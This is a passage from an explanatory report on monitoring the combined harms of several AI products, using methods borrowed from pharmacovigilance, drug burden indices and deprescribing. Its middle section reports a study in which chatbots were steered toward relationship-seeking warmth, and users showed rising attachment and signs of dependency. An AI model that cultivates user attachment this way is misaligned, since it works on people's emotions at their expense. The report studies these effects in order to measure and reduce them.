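Researchers have proposed similar monitoring for medical AI, called algorithmovigilance. Embi (2024) defines it as the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of "adverse effects of algorithms in health care", by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug effects. According to a January 2026 commentary in Clinical Leader, most proposals were still conceptual.

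Some hospitals have built working monitoring tools. Vanderbilt designed VAMOS to monitor AI across a whole health system, and *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) notes that few such tools exist. VAMOS has since become the basis of an open-source collaboration, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. In England, Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust describes FAMOS, which collects performance data from different suppliers' AI tools. It can detect a gradual decline in performance that users' complaints and incident reports often miss.

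Even in radiology, which accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the US regulator has authorised, hospitals use many devices with limited monitoring (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, 2026). Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but clinical AI is largely invisible to them, according to Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), so they cannot make up for the limited monitoring.

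A hospital can monitor every model it uses and still miss their combined effect on a patient. For example, two models can each stay accurate while their alerts together lead to too many tests for one patient. Hospitals are well placed to detect such effects because a single patient number can link every model's outputs to the same person's results. They could sort patients into the four groups used to calculate Omega and compare the groups' outcomes, using patient counts instead of reports.

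### Missing links between consumer products

No such number links a person's chatbot, video feed and bank. Public collections of chatbot conversations do not solve the problem, even when they cover several services. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude conversations from links that users had shared publicly. They removed names, email addresses and other identifying details, which protects the users but makes it harder to tell whether two conversations came from the same person. The dataset includes a count of users only for Perplexity.

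The dataset also lacks model versions for Perplexity and Claude, and the times of individual messages for Perplexity, Claude and Gemini. So an analyst could not check whether a Gemini user was chatting at one in the morning, or whether a Claude user's problem began after a model update. People also choose which conversations to share, and few would publish the ones that worry them most.

Logs from a single service are larger but show only part of a person's AI use. *WildChat*, which Yan and colleagues compare with their own collection, has about 3.2 million ChatGPT conversations from 1.8 million users. It doesn't include what those users asked other AI systems, where they may make different kinds of requests. Yan and colleagues classified 63% of requests to Perplexity as seeking information, compared with 34% of those to ChatGPT.

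AI incident databases, the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents and companies' own safety reports can help identify harmful pairs only if they list the other systems the person used, including those nobody suspects. A field for the systems "involved" is not enough, because after a distressing chat the reporter would list the companion app and leave out the sleep coach that got the user out of bed.

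### A minimum report

The form below is a proposal based on the drug report and the inventory described earlier. The right-hand column gives the example user's answers.

| Field | Example user's report |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when | Fell asleep while driving on 30 November 2026, after sleep fell from six hours a night to four and a half |
| Every AI system used in the past three months | General assistant, companions A and B, sleep coach, video feed, finance agent |
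| Systems the person suspects | Sleep coach |
| When use began or stopped | Coach began in early November; companion A two years ago |
| Amount and time of use, from the device | Companion A: two hours a day, mostly after 1 a.m.; coach: ten minutes |
| Versions or last known changes | Companion A: 14 August; general assistant: 18 November; coach: 24 November; companion B and feed: unknown |
| Effect of stopping or restarting a system | Not yet known |
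| Other possible causes | No new illness, medicine or night work |
| Why the person is reporting now | A doctor suggested it |
| Code for finding duplicates | The same random code on every report about this person |

The user blames only the coach, as many people would, because it is the newest product and the one meant to help with sleep. With the full list, an analyst can still count the report for the pair. The list also shows that the general assistant's model changed twelve days before the accident, which is another possible explanation.

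Long forms discourage people from reporting. A phone could fill in the installed apps and times of use if its owner agreed, so the owner would only have to write the description and the other causes. The form would need to ask separately about systems that an employer or lender uses. It should not ask for chat text, because the pair calculation does not need it and many people would refuse.

### False signals and how they look in data

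When a product is growing, report counts are hard to interpret without knowing the number of users. Suppose monthly reports of sleep loss with the coach and companion A rise from 10 to 40. If four times as many people now use both, complaints about billing and crashes should also rise about fourfold, and sleep loss will remain the same share of the total, but that share will rise if the products have become more dangerous together. Omega accounts for this growth, but it cannot show whether 12 reports came from a thousand people or ten million. To estimate the risk, analysts would need a survey or device data on how many people use both products, because each supplier knows only how many people use its own.

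AI registers would also have a less reliable background for comparison than drug databases. The background for a pair of drugs is usually large and stable because nearly all reports list neither drug. If most people who report an AI harm use ChatGPT, few reports will lack it, and the background for any pair that includes it will be uncertain.

Publicity and lawsuits usually produce a burst of similar reports. Some of the highest scores in the WHO database linked cerivastatin and gemfibrozil with neurological disorder, heart block and depression. Norén and colleagues checked and found about 600 very similar reports that a law firm had sent to a drug company. The reports described different patients but were not independent evidence, because they had a common origin. Within days of a news story about companions and sleep, an AI register would probably receive reports of events from months earlier,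 many containing the same phrases. Analysts can recalculate Omega using only the reports that arrived before the story.

One cluster of reports can also make many pairs appear to interact. In the WHO database, 25 reports of a squint after treatment with the same five drugs gave all ten pairs of those drugs a high score. Reports that each list the example user's six AI systems could likewise give all 15 pairs of systems a high score. A sign of this problem is that the same reports support every pair.

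Similar names can also make reports misleading. Pharmacies had confused the painkiller celecoxib (Celebrex) with the antidepressant citalopram (Celexa) and given patients the wrong one, so the database appeared to link drug abuse with taking the two together. A report that says only "Copilot" could likewise refer to any of several Microsoft products.

Heavy users are harder to account for because they have more problems of every kind, including sleep loss. In the invented reports below, neither product affects sleep. Sleep loss makes up 10% of light users' reports and 40% of heavy users', whichever of the two products they list.

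| AI use | Neither | Coach only | Companion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 800 of 8,000 | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 |
| Heavy | 200 of 500 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 300 |
| Everyone | 1,000 of 8,500 | 130 of 1,000 | 130 of 1,000 | 130 of 400 |

For all users combined, the pair formula predicts about 57 reports of sleep loss with both products, but there are 130. Omega is 1.19, with a lower bound of 0.94, which is a clear signal. The signal is false, and it appears because heavy users file three-quarters of the reports that list both products but only a tenth of those that list one. Within each row, the observed and expected counts are equal and the signal disappears. An analyst can check this only if the form records how much people use AI. If it doesn't, equally high scores for unrelated pairs, such as the coach and a homework app, are a warning sign.

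Unannounced updates can hide a real interaction or make an old one look current. For example, the baseline predicts 3 reports of sleep loss with the coach and companion A, but there were 12. If 10 of the 12 concern events after companion A's longer memory arrived on 14 August, when the baseline predicts 0.5, and the other 2 concern earlier events, when it predicts 2.5, then Omega is about 3.4 after the update and −0.3 before it. The combined score of 1.84 describes neither period. Analysts should sort reports by the date of the harm, because people may report it months later. If the supplier does not announce its updates, a monitoring centre could send the companion the same test messages every day and record when its replies change.

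A signal that passes these checks needs a study like the one in Ontario. Researchers could recruit people who use the sleep coach and agree to share their phone logs, then check whether those whose sleep has fallen below five hours used a companion more in the previous week than similar users who still sleep six. But people who cannot sleep pick up their phones, so late chats could be a result of sleep loss as well as a cause. To help separate the two, researchers could use an audiobook app as a comparison, as amoxicillin was used in Ontario. If poor sleepers used audiobooks more too, being awake would probably explain much of the companion use. If only companion use was higher, the evidence that the combination harms sleep would be stronger.

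## Scoring the cumulative burden

The methods for finding dangerous pairs test for more harm than the separate effects predict, so they miss combinations in which small effects simply add up. Suppose five apps each shorten someone's sleep by 12 minutes a night. The person loses an hour of sleep even though the apps don't interact. A trial of any one app would probably miss the effect. With 128 participants, enough to detect a 30-minute main effect in the proposed sleep trial, the chance of detecting a 12-minute loss is only about 20%.

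Doctors face this problem with anticholinergics, drugs that block acetylcholine. *Anticholinergic Medication Burden Scales* (Vennard, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) explains that older people have less acetylcholine in reserve and clear many drugs more slowly, so a total effect that a younger patient would tolerate may leave them confused. Researchers estimate that total with a burden index, a score that sums a person's exposure to one kind of effect across all their drugs.

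### The Drug Burden Index

Hilmer, Mager and colleagues (2007) introduced the best-known index that takes account of dose, in *A drug burden index to define the functional burden of medications*. It covers anticholinergic drugs and sedatives. For each one, D is the daily dose and δ is the minimum effective dose, usually the lowest recommended daily dose:

Drug Burden Index = sum over drugs of D ÷ (D + δ)

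A drug at its minimum dose scores 0.5. Doubling the dose raises the score to 0.67 and tripling it to 0.75, but no dose reaches 1. The score levels off because a drug's effect usually approaches a maximum as the dose rises.

The table works through a patient who takes three such drugs. The doses are invented.

| Drug | Daily dose (D) | Minimum effective dose (δ) | D ÷ (D + δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant | 75 mg | 25 mg | 0.75 |
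| Bladder drug | 5 mg | 5 mg | 0.50 |
| Antihistamine | 4 mg | 12 mg | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.50 |

Adding a statin would not change the total, because statins are neither anticholinergic nor sedative. Halving the antidepressant dose would lower the total by 0.15, while stopping the antihistamine would lower it by 0.25, even though the antihistamine has the lowest score of the three drugs.

The formula can give equivalent doses different scores. Suppose two antihistamines work identically and each has a minimum dose of 10 mg. Taking 10 mg of each scores 1.0, but taking 20 mg of one scores 0.67. The index therefore fails the "sham experiment" that Loewe additivity passes.

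### Scales that add expert grades

Most anticholinergic scales are simpler. Experts read the literature and grade each drug, typically from 0 for no effect to 3 for a strong one, and a clinician adds up the grades of the patient's drugs. If the experts gave the antidepressant and the bladder drug 3 each and the antihistamine 1, the patient in the table would score 7. Halving the antidepressant dose would not change the score. Adding the grades also treats a 3 as equal to three 1s, although the experts meant only to rank the drugs.

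Vennard and colleagues compared 21 scales, which list between 27 and 217 drugs. Only four account for dose. The scales were inconsistent on 74% of the high-potency drugs. The antidepressant amitriptyline is in the top grade on 20 scales. But paroxetine, another antidepressant, is in the top grade on three scales, the middle grade on 11 and the lowest on two.

These differences change which patients seem to be at risk. *Anticholinergic burden in community-dwelling older adults* (Rodríguez-Salas, Merchán-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) used five instruments to score the medicines of 365 people aged 65 or over in Málaga, Spain.

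| Instrument | Share of people with a score above zero |
|---|---|
| Anticholinergic Risk Scale | 14.8% |
| Anticholinergic Burden Classification | 17.8% |
| Anticholinergic Cognitive Burden Scale | 59.5% |
| Drug Burden Index | 60.0% |
| Anticholinergic Drug Scale | 60.5% |

The last three shares are nearly equal, but the instruments did not identify all the same people. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two instruments agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 for the Cognitive Burden Scale and the Drug Burden Index. With both shares close to 60%, this means the two instruments classified roughly one person in three differently. The highest kappa, for the Anticholinergic Drug Scale and the Drug Burden Index, was only 0.48. Some disagreement is legitimate, since the Drug Burden Index also counts sedatives.

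Agreement between two scales can also change with the drugs in use. *Consistency between anticholinergic burden scales in the elderly with fractures* covers patients at three Colombian hospitals. The Cognitive Burden Scale and the Anticholinergic Drug Scale had a kappa of 0.72 for the drugs patients took before admission and 0.28 for the drugs they received at discharge.

### What the scores predict

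Hilmer and colleagues tested their index on 3,075 people in their seventies who were living independently and functioning well. Each additional unit on the index was associated with a score 0.15 points lower on a scale of physical function, where the group averages were a little over 2, and 1.5 points lower on a timed test of matching symbols to digits, where people averaged about 35. Both differences were more than three times as large as those associated with one additional illness. But the researchers compared different people at one point in time, so they could not tell whether the drugs had caused the differences.

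Disagreement between scales matters less for prediction across a population. *Comparative predictive performance of anticholinergic burden scales for anticholinergic-related hospitalisation* (Srikartika, Youens and colleagues, 2026) tested six scales on the records of more than 300,000 older people a year in Western Australia. It examined how well each scale predicted hospital visits in the following year for problems such as falls, cognitive impairment and constipation. The main measure was the c-statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a person who later has such a visit than to one who does not. It ranged only from 0.726 to 0.737. Every model also included age, sex and other illnesses, which probably accounted for much of the predictive accuracy and so made the scales look more alike.

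A high score is a weak guide to what will happen to one person. The average predicted risk of a hospital visit related to cognitive impairment was about 2.6%. Among the tenth of exposed people with the highest burden, it was between 5.3% and 7.6%, depending on the scale. More than nine in ten people in that group would therefore have no such visit. A clinic could sensibly review their medicines first, but it could not tell them that their medicines would soon put them in hospital.

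*Relationship between drug burden and physical and cognitive functions* tested 140 nursing home patients with dementia and found that a higher drug burden index was not associated with worse function, although dementia itself may have obscured any effect. Conversely, a Cochrane review of people with dementia or cognitive impairment cautions that anticholinergic drugs may appear to increase deaths only because doctors give them more often to people who are already likely to die.

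### Whether lowering a score helps

A trial can separate the drugs' effects from those of the illnesses they treat. Holland, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of effectiveness and safety of pharmacist independent prescribers in care homes*, randomly assigned 49 groups of care homes and their doctors and analysed 876 residents. A pharmacist who could prescribe visited half of the groups weekly for six months and reviewed every resident's medicines. About two-thirds of the pharmacists' clinical changes stopped a drug or reduced its dose.

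The average Drug Burden Index fell from 0.72 to 0.66 with the pharmacists and rose from 0.70 to 0.73 without them. After adjustment, it was 17% lower with the pharmacists. The rate of falls was 9% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 26% higher. Hospital admissions, deaths, independence and quality of life did not differ significantly either.

Holland and colleagues suggest that six months was too short, since earlier studies linking the index to harm followed people for at least a year. The reduction was also small, at 17% of 0.73, or about 0.12 units. Even if the association Hilmer and colleagues found were entirely causal, a reduction of that size would improve physical function by about 0.02 points and the symbol test by about 0.2, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect.

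Other trials also leave it unclear whether lowering the score helps the patient. *Deprescribing Anticholinergic Medications in Hospitalised Older Adults*, a systematic review, found that hospital programmes generally improved burden scores, but only one study reported patients' health outcomes. A Cochrane review that searched the literature up to November 2022 could not determine whether reducing the burden is safe or protects cognition. *Impact of Deprescribing Among Older Adults in Primary Care Settings* cites two trials in which pharmacists' medication reviews did not even lower the score within six months.

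The R2D2 trial (*Reducing Risk of Dementia Through Deprescribing*) should give a better answer. The Regenstrief Institute describes it as the first randomised trial of whether reducing or stopping anticholinergic drugs improves cognition. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as active but no longer recruiting, and no results appear to be available yet.

### What an AI index would need

An AI burden index would need to cover one outcome at a time. The Drug Burden Index can count an antidepressant and an antihistamine in one score because both can impair the same functions. A score that added lost sleep to lost money would have no clear meaning, and a person could lower it by fixing the less serious problem.

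Each system also needs a dose unit that reflects how it affects the outcome. Minutes of use are a plausible unit for a video feed. For the sleep coach, a better unit is how much it has shortened the user's time in bed each night, which doesn't depend on the ten minutes a day the user spends in the app.

Finally, the index needs a measured dose-response curve for each kind of system, showing how the outcome changes as the dose rises. The best example so far comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which varied the intensity of a chatbot's relationship-seeking behavior toward its user.

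### Five strengths of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues altered the open language model Llama 3.1 with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous and inclined to talk about its own supposed feelings, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They used five strengths, from −1 (most distant) through 0 (unaltered) to +1 (warmest). In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, with little loss of coherence.

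The researchers set each level of warmth by steering the models rather than by written instructions, because a participant can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models moved by less than 0.25 points.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. Participants talked with their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started the conversations completed the final session.

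People found the model most engaging at a warmth strength of +0.5, and their attachment to it and interest in future AI companionship also peaked there. The warmest model scored lower on all three measures. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort some people feel at robots that look almost human.

The next table compares all the relationship-seeking models with all the distant ones. Participants gave each rating on a scale from 0 to 100.

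| Rating | Average gap | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose in all groups, faster with warmer models |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Feeling declined in all groups, faster with warmer models |

With repeated exposure, people enjoyed the warm models less but felt sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that also occurs in addiction. The evidence for wanting is weaker than the evidence for liking because it rests mainly on one question about sadness, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model.

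In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and were contacted again a month later. By then, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. In the four-week trial, warm models raised that interest by 5.8 points compared with distant ones. At the end, 44% of the four-week participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, twice the odds among people who had just finished a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so other differences may have contributed.

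Using a warm model for four weeks did not measurably improve or worsen mental health compared with using a distant one. The estimated differences were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the confidence intervals exclude differences much above 0.1. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. The trial did not randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one helped or harmed people.

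The results also include a case in which the effects of two features added up. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they liked the model less over time but felt sadder to leave it. One more person fell into this category for every 23 given a warm model instead of a distant one, and for every 23 who had personal conversations instead of political ones. For a warm model and personal conversations together, it was one more for every 11. These rates are about 4.3, 4.3 and 9.1 percentage points, so the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate ones. An evaluator who looked only for an interaction would probably report no problem.

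### Why minutes are a poor total

An index that adds up minutes would give every participant in this trial about the same score, whether their model was warm or distant, because they all talked for about the same time. Multiplying minutes by warmth would rank the warmest model above the moderately warm one, even though the moderately warm one produced more attachment. The Drug Burden Index formula has the same problem, because D ÷ (D + δ) always rises with dose. An index for attachment would have to use the response measured at each level of warmth.

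The index could not simply add the strengths of two companions. Two companions at +0.5 add up to +1, but the response to one companion at +1 was weaker than the response to one at +0.5. Nobody has measured the response to two at once. How the response changes with strength also depends on the outcome measured. Belief that AI systems are really conscious kept rising with warmth instead of peaking, so an index for that belief would need different weights.

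An update can move users along the curve even if they spend the same amount of time with the model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of about 0.28, below the level at which attachment peaks. A somewhat warmer version could therefore increase attachment, while a much warmer one could reduce it.

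The burden also depends on the shape of the curve for time, which this trial did not measure. Suppose one person spends 30 minutes on each of four apps and another spends 120 minutes on one. If each app follows the Drug Burden Index formula with a δ of 30 minutes, the first person scores 2.0 and the second scores 0.8. If instead the first half hour on any app is harmless, the first person has no harmful use and the second has 90 minutes. The same total time can therefore produce very different burdens, and which person is worse off depends on the curve. Legal limits on screen time have the same weakness. The example user spends two hours a day with companion A, at least twelve times the length of the trial's conversations, so applying the trial's results to that much use would be a guess.

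### A sum that mathematicians can prove

Privacy has a cumulative measure that doesn't require guessing a curve. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that sees how many of its staff are receiving prenatal care. If the total rises by one on the day someone joins the company, the employer can infer that the new employee is pregnant, even though the total alone seems harmless.

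Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to each published result. An analysis satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and better privacy.

The proof that these losses add up is short. Suppose two analyses use independent noise, with levels ε₁ and ε₂. The probability of seeing a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. One person's data can change the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change the product by at most:

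e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The same argument works for any number of analyses. If three companies publish statistics at levels of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined level is 1.0 and the largest possible factor is about 2.7. An attacker who starts out 10% sure that someone is pregnant could become at most 23% sure from these results. With ten companies at 0.5 each, the combined level is 5, the factor is about 148, and the attacker could become 94% sure.

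Steinke shows that no smaller total is always safe. But the worst case in his example requires all the random noise to fall on the same side of zero, which happens about one time in a thousand for ten analyses. If designers accept a tiny chance that the guarantee fails, the total can grow much more slowly. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) gives a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of analyses.

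Engineers call the permitted total a privacy budget. Within one system, the designer sets the budget and decides how much each analysis may use, but nobody does this across companies. The sum holds even if the companies don't coordinate, but each can choose a modest ε without knowing how many others have data on the same person. A company that publishes exact figures has no finite ε, so the sum cannot include it. The guarantee also covers only what an analysis reveals, so it does not limit what the general assistant's supplier can learn from the example user's email.

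Privacy losses add because mathematicians defined ε, the measure of loss in differential privacy, to make them add. No similar definition exists for effects on sleep or loneliness, so an index of either must be based on measurements, and summing each system's effects could give the wrong total.

### A trial index for the example user

The example user's most urgent problem is lost sleep, so the trial index covers only that. It uses the Drug Burden Index formula, with a dose measure suited to each system. For companion A and the video feed, the dose is minutes of use after the planned bedtime. Suppose the phone's log shows 110 minutes for companion A and 25 for the feed. The sleep coach has cut the planned time in bed by 60 minutes, and companion B sends one notification a night. The general assistant and the finance agent do nothing at night, so they score zero.

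Each δ is the dose at which a system has half its maximum effect on sleep. Nobody has measured these values, so the ones used here are assumed. In the first set of weights, δ is 30 minutes for companion A, the feed and the coach, and three notifications for companion B. In the second set, δ is 10 minutes for the feed and 90 for companion A, on the assumption that video keeps people awake more than chat does. The table also gives each system's total daily minutes and a set of invented expert grades.

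| System | Minutes per day | Expert grade | Index, first weights | Index, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion A | 120 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Video feed | 75 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| General assistant | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Companion B | 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sleep coach | 10 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Finance agent | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 270 | 8 | 2.16 | 2.18 |

Companion A ranks first by minutes and under the first set of weights, but falls to third under the second set, while the feed rises from third to first. The coach ranks fifth by minutes but first by expert grade. The index total barely changes between the two sets of weights, from 2.16 to 2.18, so a stable total doesn't show that the ranking is reliable.

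The index also leaves out the link between the coach and companion A. If the user stopped using the coach and went back to chatting after dinner, both their scores would fall to zero and the total under the first weights would drop to 0.70. Someone who looked only at the coach's score would expect a total of 1.49.

Researchers could replace the invented weights with measured ones. They could record night-time use and sleep for a few thousand volunteers, estimate each δ from half of them, and test the index on the other half. The index would be worth using only if it predicted lost sleep better than total minutes of use or the number of systems. Even then, like the drug scores, it could not prove that the exposure caused the harm.

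Until someone does this, a burden score is useful mainly for deciding where to look. The example user's results are a good reason to examine the coach, companion A and the feed before the general assistant, which has the third-highest total minutes but no role at night. They don't justify choosing among those three, or support a supplier's claim that its product is safer than a competitor's. Insurers and employers should not use such a score to judge anyone.

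A score can also help one person track changes if the weights stay fixed. If the user reduced the late chats from 110 minutes to 30, companion A's score under the first weights would fall from 0.79 to 0.50. That would confirm lower exposure, but the care home trial gives reason not to treat a lower score as better health. The user already has a device that measures sleep, and should judge the change by whether they sleep longer.

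## Withdrawing a system safely

When an evaluator suspects that an AI system is harming someone, alone or in combination with other systems, stopping its use can also carry risks, as stopping a drug can. Doctors distinguish withdrawal effects, which are harms caused by stopping a drug, from the return of the problem that the drug was treating. Someone who gives up an AI system may miss it badly, lose help that they needed, or replace it with something worse.

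### How doctors stop a drug

Scott, Hilmer and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Inappropriate Polypharmacy*, set out deprescribing in five steps:

1. List every drug and the reason for it, as in a brown bag review.
2. Judge the patient's overall risk of harm from drugs, which determines how thorough the review should be. The number of drugs is the best single predictor. Age over 80, cognitive impairment and having several prescribers also matter.
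3. Assess each drug. It is a candidate for stopping if it has no valid purpose, treats another drug's side effect, does more harm than good, no longer works, is unlikely to help within the patient's remaining lifespan, or is too much of a burden.
4. Rank the candidates. Drugs with the most harm and least benefit go first, but the doctor also considers which are easiest to stop and which the patient is most willing to give up.
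5. Stop one drug at a time, monitor the patient, tell everyone involved in their care, and record the result.

The purpose of a drug affects how much the monitoring can reveal. Someone who stops a painkiller they needed will know within days, but someone who stops a drug that prevents strokes will feel the same whether or not their risk has risen, so the doctor has to rely on evidence from trials. Similarly, if the example user gave up the general assistant, they would soon notice that work reports took longer, while a person who turns off a scam-call filter may notice nothing until a scammer gets through.

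### Tapering and withdrawal

The body adapts to some drugs and stays adapted for a time after they are suddenly stopped. Benzodiazepines calm the nervous system, which gradually compensates by becoming more excitable. Hand reports in *Guideline details slow, personalized approach to benzodiazepine tapers* that ten medical and professional societies warned in June 2025 that sudden dose cuts can cause life-threatening withdrawal. Prescribers therefore taper these drugs by reducing the dose a little, waiting to see how the patient copes, and pausing or going back a step if necessary.

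Withdrawal can look like relapse. If someone stops taking a sedative for insomnia and sleeps badly, withdrawal is the more likely cause when the poor sleep starts within days, comes with symptoms they never had before, such as trembling, and fades over several weeks. Insomnia that returns alone and persists is more likely to be the original problem. The two are often hard to tell apart, because withdrawal can also make the original symptom temporarily worse than it was before treatment. Restarting the drug may relieve either problem, so relief doesn't show which one the person had. Reducing the dose gradually gives better evidence, since symptoms that appear after each cut and fade before the next one suggest withdrawal.

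*Development and validation of deprescribing algorithms for kidney failure* treats every withdrawal as a trial of treatment, with monitoring planned in advance. That approach suits AI systems too, because nobody can predict with much confidence how a particular person will react to losing a system.

### Fewer drugs and better health

Information alone persuades some patients to stop taking a drug. In the EMPOWER trial, long-term benzodiazepine users received a brochure about the risks and how to taper. Six months later, 27% had stopped, compared with 5% under usual care. *Effect of a Pharmacist-Led Educational Intervention on Inappropriate Medication Prescriptions* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2018) reports a follow-up trial, D-PRESCRIBE, in which pharmacists in Quebec sent a brochure to the patient and a recommendation to the doctor. Within six months, 43% of the 248 patients in the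 intervention group had stopped the targeted drug, compared with 12% of the 241 under usual care. No one needed hospital treatment for an adverse event, but 29 of the 77 people who tried to taper sedatives reported withdrawal symptoms. The main outcome was whether patients stopped collecting prescriptions, which does not show whether they had fewer falls or thought more clearly.

A website version of EMPOWER had a smaller effect. *Electronic Intervention for Patient-Managed Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Humphreys, Hagedorn and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 161 patients of the US veterans' health service. Ten of the 82 people offered the website stopped taking benzodiazepines, compared with two of the other 79. Anxiety, sleep and quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups. This was a weak test of the health effects of stopping, because the website led only about one person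 in ten to stop. Even if stopping reduced each of those people's anxiety by 5 points on the 21-point scale, the group's average would fall by only about half a point.

The wider evidence is similar. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines* (Zeraatkar, Kumbargere Nagraj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 49 trials of ways to help people stop taking benzodiazepines and similar sedatives. Educating patients may lead 144 more people in every 1,000 to stop, although the evidence is of low certainty. It probably makes little or no difference to physical function, mental health or insomnia. This is fairly reassuring for patients who fear that they will sleep worse, although disappointing for anyone who expected better health.

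Reviewing all of a patient's medicines has also reduced drug use more clearly than it has improved health. *A narrative review of evidence to guide deprescribing among older adults* describes a trial of the five-step protocol in 95 people. After a year, the protocol group took an average of 1.9 fewer regular medicines, while the usual-care group took 0.1 more. Survival and other health outcomes were not significantly worse, but a trial this small could easily miss a rare harm.

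The largest of these trials of medication review had 2,008 participants in four European countries, all aged 70 or over and taking at least five long-term drugs. Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)*, had a doctor and a pharmacist review each patient's medicines with the help of software. Inappropriate prescribing fell, mainly because doctors stopped drugs. Over the next year, 21.9% of the intervention group had a drug-related hospital admission, compared with 22.4% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of first admissions in the two groups, was 0.95 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.17), so the true effect could be anything from a 23% reduction to a 17% increase. Only about half of the intervention group had any recommendation in place after two months, which would dilute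 any benefit.

### When reducing a dose does harm

Studies of opioid painkillers give the strongest reason for caution. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, followed 19,377 long-term patients whose doctors had tapered their doses. Between one and two years after the taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher than before the taper, and the rate of mental health crises was 52% higher. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* covers 199,836 people on stable doses. Tapering was associated with a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide. Outcomes after abrupt stopping did not differ significantly from those on a stable dose, but this doesn't mean abrupt stopping is safer than tapering, because doctors may have chosen it for different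 kinds of patients.

*Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, however, finds a lower risk of overdose among people who had recently begun long-term treatment at high doses and began tapering within three months. The opioid guideline from CDC (2022), the US public health agency, cites one study that associated stopping for at least three months with about half the risk of overdose, and another in which stopping carried more risk for people who had taken opioids longer. Length of use may explain part of the conflict. None of these studies randomly assigned patients to taper, and a doctor may reduce a dose because the patient is already in trouble.

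These results show that gradual reduction isn't automatically safe and that harm may appear long after the first few weeks. They don't transfer directly to AI, because chatbots don't cause opioid withdrawal.

### Losing an AI companion

Companies have changed or withdrawn AI companions several times, usually for all users at once. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users complained that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The company restored the earlier behaviour for existing customers the following month.

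Soulmate, a smaller companion app, closed at the end of September 2023 with about a week's notice. Some users grieved, and some tried to rebuild their companion in another app.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend, and after protests the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Users kept their accounts and saved conversations, so many of them were grieving for the way the model talked. An inventory that records only whether an app is still installed would miss this kind of loss.

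These accounts come mostly from people upset enough to post online or speak to a journalist, so they show that losing a companion can cause grief, but not how often it does.

Many people also stop using chatbots without a service shutting down. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom *Living with AI Companions* reached again after about a year, 108 no longer used chatbots. The study did not assign anyone to stop, so a change in these people's lives could just as easily have led them to quit as resulted from quitting.

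### Two weeks without AI assistants

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) noted in August that little research compares using a chatbot with abstaining. In November, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the best evidence so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, which made it harder to switch from ChatGPT to a competitor.

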